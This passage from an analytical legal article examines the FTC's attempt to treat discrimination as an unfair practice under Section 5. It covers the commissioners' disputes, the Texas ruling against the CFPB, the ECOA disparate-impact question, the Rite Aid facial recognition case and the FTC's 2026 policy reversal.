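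Khan and Slaughter addressed this last possibility in their Napleton statement. They reasoned that a benefit does not count if the company could have obtained it without the harmful conduct. This rule works much like a less discriminatory alternative test. Suppose an online store's fraud-detection formula saves customers $1 million a year through lower prices but wrongly flags women more often than men, which costs women an extra $600,000 in fees. The formula passes a simple comparison of benefit and harm. But if another formula would save the same $1 million and cost women only $200,000, the saving no longer counts in the first formula's favor under the Napleton rule, and the first formula is unfair.

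The table shows how the two tests would treat the store's formula, assuming that detecting fraud is a legitimate need and that the harm meets the other two conditions for unfairness.

| Extra cost to women | Available alternative | Housing test | Unfairness test with the Napleton rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | Saves $1 million; costs women $200,000 | Unlawful | Unfair |
| $600,000 | Saves $700,000; costs women $200,000 | Depends on whether the smaller saving meets the store's need | Unfair: $400,000 of avoidable harm for $300,000 of extra savings |
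| $600,000 | None | Lawful | Lawful |
| $1.2 million | None | Lawful | Unfair |

The bottom row is the situation that worried Phillips, and the Napleton rule does not help there. Because the store has no alternative, the whole $1 million counts as a benefit. The FTC must again compare totals, and the store loses because the harm is larger. The majority could have defended this result by saying that a company should not harm consumers more than it helps them, even if it has no other way of doing business. That is a reasonable view of consumer protection, but the majority would have had to concede that the FTC could forbid what the housing test would allow.

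The Napleton rule also depends on what the FTC regards as the harmful conduct. If it is the formula, the FTC has to find another formula that works. If it is the disparity, the FTC can say that the store should have treated men and women alike, without having to show that this was feasible. The distinction mattered little for the car dealers, who could cap their markups or charge everyone the same one, but it would matter much more for a company whose model has no obvious replacement. When Khan and colleagues defended the Section 5 count in Coulter, they did not address the comparison with housing law or offer to adopt the last step of the housing-law test as a limit on their own theory.

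### What the extra count added

Phillips called the Passport count "entirely gratuitous". He wrote that ECOA already covered the conduct, and that the FTC did not need the count to get its injunction and could not use it to obtain refunds or penalties. In his view, the majority included it only to announce that the FTC now had power over discrimination. Holyoak also found the Coulter count superfluous.

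Phillips's own summary of the Passport complaint suggests the two counts may not have overlapped completely. He described the ECOA count as a challenge to the markup policy, whereas the unfair-discrimination count also concerned the extra fees, which ECOA may not have covered. Holyoak had a stronger case for overlap in Coulter, where she wrote that both counts addressed the same alleged conduct.

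The Coulter majority replied that one course of conduct can break two laws. Khan and colleagues wrote that the dissenters' reading would give companies "effective immunity" from Section 5 whenever they also violated an antidiscrimination law. But the dissenters had argued that the count achieved nothing and, separately, that Section 5 does not cover discrimination, not that the overlap barred the count. Holyoak pointed out that immunity means exemption from liability, so the majority had assumed that liability existed. The majority named no relief that the count had added.

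Mayer Brown expected that the FTC could cite the Passport count as precedent in a later case unrelated to credit. Ferguson objected to using settlements this way. Auto Remarketing's *From the editor* quotes his complaint that the majority was creating "an endlessly recursive legal loop" by treating uncontested accusations as law.

### What companies could know

The dissenters also thought the theory unfair to businesses that wanted to obey the law. Phillips wrote that such businesses would have to wait and see what the Commission chose to condemn. Holyoak warned that business owners might have no practical way to learn that their practices had caused a disparity, or that the disparity affected a class Congress had never defined. The Coulter majority promised to decide each case on its facts. Ferguson saw that as part of the problem, because only the majority knew which kinds of discrimination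 it would prohibit.

Some of this uncertainty exists under ECOA too. A dealer that does not record its customers' race may be unaware of a disparity whichever law applies, and Phillips supported ECOA charges anyway. A finance company had even warned Passport. Section 5 adds uncertainty about which traits and transactions the law covers. A dating app, for example, has no list of protected classes to consult under Section 5, as a lender does under ECOA. Kelley Drye advised companies to look to existing civil rights laws and to avoid obvious problems such as charging different prices by race. This sensible advice would not have helped the Princeton Review determine whether its ZIP-code prices were lawful. Khan and colleagues did not address the lack of notice in Coulter.

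Holyoak was especially concerned about individuals, because the FTC had charged one of Coulter's general managers as well as the company. She thought that people facing personal liability over statistics might protect themselves by bringing race into everyday business decisions. The Supreme Court had expressed a similar concern about housing in 2015. The dealer settlements ease this concern somewhat, since a dealer can comply with their limits on markups without considering anyone's race. But a company that uses an algorithm may have to compare the algorithm's results by race to discover a disparity. Slaughter had wanted to encourage such testing, but Holyoak listed audits among the undesirable precautions the theory would produce.

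Holyoak's remaining objection was that claiming a broad new power over discrimination would make Congress less likely to grant the FTC's requests for more funding or for the return of its power to seek refunds for consumers, which the Supreme Court had curtailed in 2021. At a House hearing in July 2024, the subcommittee chairman urged Khan to regain Congress's trust. Holyoak also reminded her colleagues that the FTC's earlier overuse of unfairness had "ended poorly".

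## What courts and agencies have decided

No judge ever had to decide whether any of the FTC's unfair-discrimination counts was valid. The closest ruling came in a case against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which lost.

### The Texas ruling on the word "unfair"

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banned unfair practices in consumer finance, and defined "unfair" in the same terms as the FTC's three-part test. In March 2022 the bureau announced that it considered discrimination unfair. Its director, Chopra, had made the gap-filler argument while at the FTC. In its revised manual, the bureau told examiners to obtain companies' algorithms and customer demographics, and to check whether the companies tested their own decisions for discrimination. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Bankers Association and five other business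 groups sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*.

In his *Opinion and Order* (2023), Judge J. Campbell Barker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled for the business groups. The bureau had argued that discrimination can meet all three parts of the test, and Barker wrote that this had "a certain appeal", given how broad the definition is. But he applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, so a plausible reading of "unfair" was not enough. The doctrine applied because companies were spending millions of dollars a year to comply with the manual, and because the bureau's reading could override the choices that Congress and the states had made about which groups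 to protect and which defenses to allow.

Barker also relied on the wording of Dodd-Frank, which tells the bureau to protect consumers from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices "and from discrimination". He inferred that Congress saw discrimination as separate. A critical blog post, Public Citizen's *Chamber of Commerce’s Forum Shopping Pays Off in Discrimination/Unfairness Case*, points out that lawyers often treat deception as a kind of unfairness, even though the statute lists both. This is a good answer to Barker's inference, since items in a list can overlap. The post also disputes that the power was new, citing a 1978 order in which the Civil Aeronautics Board used its unfairness authority against discrimination. One order by a different agency is weak support, and it does not show that a court agreed.

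Six consumer and community groups had supported the bureau in a brief, NCLC's *Consumer Advocates Amicus brief Chamber v. CFPB* (2022). They made the same argument that Slaughter and Khan had made in Napleton, and added that discrimination is unfair in the ordinary sense. Barker's ruling suggests that such an argument can be sound on its own terms and still lose, because it does not supply the clear authorization he required.

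The ruling does not bind the FTC, which was not a party, and it interprets a different statute. Barker's point about the phrase "and from discrimination" does not apply to the FTC Act, which contains no such phrase, but most of his other reasoning does. He reviewed the FTC's use of its own unfairness power and found that officials had sometimes tied it to consumer choice and had more recently read it more broadly. He concluded that this history left the meaning of unfairness unclear, which counts against the agency under the major questions doctrine. The FTC would also have been claiming power over much more of the economy than the bureau did.

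No appeals court reviewed the decision. Barker had also held the bureau's funding unconstitutional, as a precedent of the Fifth Circuit appeals court required, but the Supreme Court rejected that precedent in 2024. The Fifth Circuit could then have reviewed the ruling on unfairness, but the bureau, by then under the Trump administration, agreed with the business groups to end the case. The court dismissed the bureau's appeal with prejudice on April 30, 2025, according to Orrick's *CFPB dismisses and withdraws from several cases* (2025), so the bureau cannot revive it.

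### The count missing from Asbury

Ferguson accused the FTC's Democratic majority of avoiding a similar test. On August 16, 2024, the day after the Coulter complaint, the FTC brought an administrative case against Asbury Automotive, one of the country's largest dealer groups. According to Witte (2024), in *The FTC's Unanimously Divided Approach to Car Dealer Discrimination*, the main allegations were that Asbury charged Black customers nearly $300 more than white customers for the same add-ons, and encouraged employees to slip add-ons into the contracts of Latino customers and non-native English speakers more often. The FTC charged discrimination under ECOA but did not add an unfair-discrimination count.

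Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the discrimination alleged against Asbury "substantively identical" to that alleged against Coulter. The difference was that Coulter had settled, while Asbury intended to fight and could eventually have taken the case to a federal appeals court. He concluded that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory. He argued that Congress had given courts the final authority to decide what is unfair, and that a settlement proves little about the law because innocent companies also settle to save money. Holyoak (2024) called the missing count "telling".

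Ferguson's explanation is plausible, but the majority may also have left out the Section 5 count because the ECOA count already covered the conduct and a novel second count would have given Asbury another issue to appeal. In Coulter, however, the majority added a Section 5 count even though it already had an ECOA count. Its statements defending the theory in Napleton, Passport and Coulter all came before Ferguson's accusation. Witte, of the Consumer Federation of America, defended both theories three weeks after the accusation but did not discuss why the FTC had left one out.

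Including the count might not have led to a ruling anyway. Asbury sued in October 2024 to challenge the FTC's authority to hear the case in-house, and in June 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, paused its proceeding until that suit was over.

### Whether ECOA covers disparate impact

The question of whether ECOA covers unintentional disparities still came up in Asbury. In Coulter, Khan and colleagues had cited 17 cases for their claim that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate impact. Ferguson replied that none of those courts had decided whether ECOA meets the standard the Supreme Court set in its 2015 housing decision, under which courts look for statutory language about the consequences of an action.

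Several district courts held before 2015 that ECOA covers disparate impact, and others accepted such claims afterward, but Ferguson found none that had applied the 2015 standard. The appeals court cases are weaker support than the majority suggested. By Ferguson's account, the Sixth Circuit only assumed in 2005 that such claims exist, then ruled against the plaintiff. The closest to a holding is *Miller v. American Express* (1982), in which the Ninth Circuit considered whether a regulation could impose liability without proof of either intent or disparate impact. Some district courts have treated *Miller* as settling that ECOA covers disparate impact, and Ferguson conceded that it "arguably" did. The FTC, however, wrote in its 2026 policy statement that no appeals court had held this.

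The FTC also dismissed the district court decisions because they bind nobody outside each case. That is correct, but it is equally true of the Texas ruling, which the FTC cited to support its reading of Section 5. Khan and colleagues were more consistent, treating such decisions as able to persuade other courts but not bind them.

Ferguson has the better argument about ECOA's wording. The Act forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on listed grounds. It has no phrase about effects like the one in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Khan and colleagues pointed to an exemption for nonprofit credit programs that serve their own members or economically disadvantaged people. They reasoned that, because neither group is a protected class, the exemption would be pointless if ECOA covered only intentional discrimination. Ferguson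 replied that the exemption would let a nonprofit arrange credit specifically for its female members, for example. The exemption therefore has a use on either reading.

The legislative history favors the majority. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited employment cases on disparate impact as a guide. The FTC answered that an earlier Congress had written the basic ban in 1974. But Congress reenacted the ban in 1976, so the report is some evidence of what legislators then understood it to mean. How much weight that evidence gets depends on the judge, and the Supreme Court now gives such reports much less than it did when the early ECOA cases were decided.

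Republican commissioners had voted for such ECOA counts, including Phillips in Napleton and Ferguson and Holyoak in Asbury. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review their pending cases. That July, the FTC let its lawyers withdraw the ECOA count against Asbury. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the lawyers lacked evidence of disparate treatment, so the count could proceed only on a disparate impact theory, which the order disfavored. He did not discuss the alleged encouragement to target Latino customers, which would have been evidence of intent if the FTC could prove it.

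The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further and changed Regulation B, the main regulation under ECOA. It adopted the change as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Since July 21, 2026, the regulation has stated that ECOA does not recognize the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had reached the same conclusion in June, reasoning that a ban on discriminating "on the basis of" a trait covers only intentional discrimination.

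Under the new regulation, the bureau will still treat it as intentional discrimination when a lender adopts a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. A lender that penalizes certain ZIP codes because Black families live there would therefore violate ECOA. Under the bureau's reading, ECOA does not cover a model that penalizes the same ZIP codes because they predict late payments, if nobody at the lender had race in mind. Slaughter and her coauthors argued in 2021 that the law should cover this kind of proxy discrimination too.

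The change is also less complete for car dealers. Khan and colleagues noted that the Federal Reserve, rather than the bureau, writes the ECOA regulation for certain dealers, including Coulter, and that the Federal Reserve's official commentary accepted disparate impact. The FTC called the Federal Reserve's views less relevant because Congress had transferred most of its authority to the bureau. This reasoning does not address the dealers over whom the Federal Reserve kept authority.

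Courts may settle the question soon. In May 2026, advocacy groups and private companies challenged the bureau's rule in federal court in Washington, D.C. Some of the plaintiffs help lenders find bias in credit algorithms (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). They argue that the rule is contrary to law and that the bureau's acting director was not lawfully in office (Orrick, 2026). The court could strike down the rule on the second ground without interpreting ECOA. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed another suit in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Under *Loper Bright*, a court that does interpret ECOA will not have to defer to the bureau or the Justice Department.

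### Rite Aid and careless use of an algorithm

In December 2023 the FTC used its unfairness authority against a biased algorithm without charging discrimination. Its complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned facial recognition software that the company used in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers' faces with images of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When it reported a match, employees might follow or search the shopper, order them to leave, or call the police. The FTC alleged that thousands of matches were wrong. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

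The FTC called it unfair for Rite Aid to use the software without reasonable safeguards. According to the complaint, the company did not test the software's accuracy before using it, keep poor-quality images out of the database, track false matches or train employees properly. As further evidence of carelessness, the FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas than in plurality-white areas, and that Rite Aid had failed to consider the risk of errors linked to race or sex.

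Rite Aid settled, agreeing not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected, along with algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to test for errors, including differences by race. The vote was 3–0, with the same three Democrats who approved the FloatMe complaint. The case therefore doesn't show how a court or Republican commissioners would have decided it.

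Still, the approach in Rite Aid avoids most of the Republican objections. A search based on a false match harms an innocent shopper of any race, so the FTC does not need a list of protected classes. The company's conduct, using an untested system, is also clearly separate from the injury, which answers the complaint that the majority in Passport had treated a disparity as both. In these respects the case resembles the data security cases that Phillips accepted. The Rite Aid charge would have survived on the false matches alone if the FTC had removed every mention of race, but the Passport count would have failed because it depended entirely on the disparity.

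The approach works only when an algorithm makes harmful mistakes. The Princeton Review meant to charge its ZIP-code prices, so better testing would not have revealed an error. Reducing errors also does not necessarily make them equal across groups. A store might cut false matches from 100 to 10 among its white customers and from 200 to 20 among the same number of Black customers. Black customers would still be twice as likely to face a mistaken search, despite the far better safeguards.

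The Texas ruling does not prevent cases of this kind, because Barker's injunction left the bureau free to pursue practices that are unfair for reasons other than the manual's theory of discrimination. The FTC's 2026 policy statement does not mention Rite Aid or rule out charges over poor safeguards. The part of the Rite Aid settlement on testing for racial differences is harder to reconcile with the current FTC's views, since the agency called race-based analysis of outcomes "pernicious" when it announced the policy.

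### The August 2026 policy

On August 7, 2026, the FTC's two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted 2–0 to adopt a policy statement on discrimination. Under the statement, the FTC will not bring disparate impact claims under any statute or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. It will still bring disparate treatment claims under ECOA, so it could again charge a company like FloatMe.

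Most of the arguments in the FTC's statement against the unfair-discrimination theory come from the Republican dissents. The FTC added a constitutional argument that disparate impact liability pushes companies to balance outcomes by race and so conflicts with the guarantee of equal protection. It relied on a 2009 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote only for himself. Six years later, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in housing. The FTC also cited a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that identified three limits that could avoid the conflict in employment cases: employers must have real room to justify their policies, the plaintiff must show a strong causal link, and any alternative must serve the employer's goals equally well. The FTC objected that the Democratic majority had adopted none of these limits. That objection supports narrowing the theory, but it does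 not explain why the FTC should also give up cases of intentional discrimination under Section 5. The FTC's only argument for giving up those cases was its reading of the statute.

The FTC also agreed to modify some compliance obligations for Napleton, Passport and an individual formerly associated with Coulter. The complaint against Napleton had no unfair-discrimination count, so the change in that case reflects the FTC's new view of ECOA. The announcement did not include Rhinelander or FloatMe.

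The policy does not override state law, and Dealership Guy notes that state attorneys general and consumers can still bring disparate impact cases. The table shows which legal options remain for different kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Can the FTC act under its 2026 policy? | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| A lender deliberately charges Latino borrowers more | Yes, under ECOA | Private suits under ECOA; state law |
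| A lender's neutral pricing policy costs Latino borrowers more | No | Private suits under ECOA, if courts keep accepting disparate impact; state law |
| A landlord's neutral screening rule excludes more Black applicants | No; the FTC does not enforce housing law | Fair Housing Act; state law |
| A shop deliberately charges Black cash customers more | No | § 1981; state law |
| A shop's ZIP-code prices burden one racial group more | No | State law, if it covers such prices |
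| A store's untested software falsely identifies shoppers as thieves | Probably, as an ordinary unfairness case | State law |

Slaughter's theory is most likely to survive in the states, because many have their own bans on unfair practices and their courts can interpret "unfair" differently. But under some of those laws judges must consider the FTC's interpretations, and companies will now cite the 2026 statement. Private suits are a limited substitute for public enforcement because, as Witte pointed out, buyers rarely know that others paid less, and many have signed contracts that require arbitration or forbid class actions.

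Slaughter had been off the Commission for 17 months and had no vote on the policy. Civil rights and consumer groups have sued over the bureau's rule, which is easier to challenge than the FTC's statement because the statement mainly describes cases the agency will not bring, and courts seldom order an agency to prosecute.

A later Commission could reverse the policy by a simple vote, because the FTC specified that the statement binds neither the agency nor the public. But since the June 2026 decision in Slaughter's own case, the president can remove commissioners who disagree with the White House. A new president could also rescind the executive order, and the Justice Department could withdraw its opinions. Even then, the first company to contest a revived unfair-discrimination count could cite the FTC's own argument that Section 5 does not allow one. A judge would then have to decide whether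 it does, which the settlements left open.
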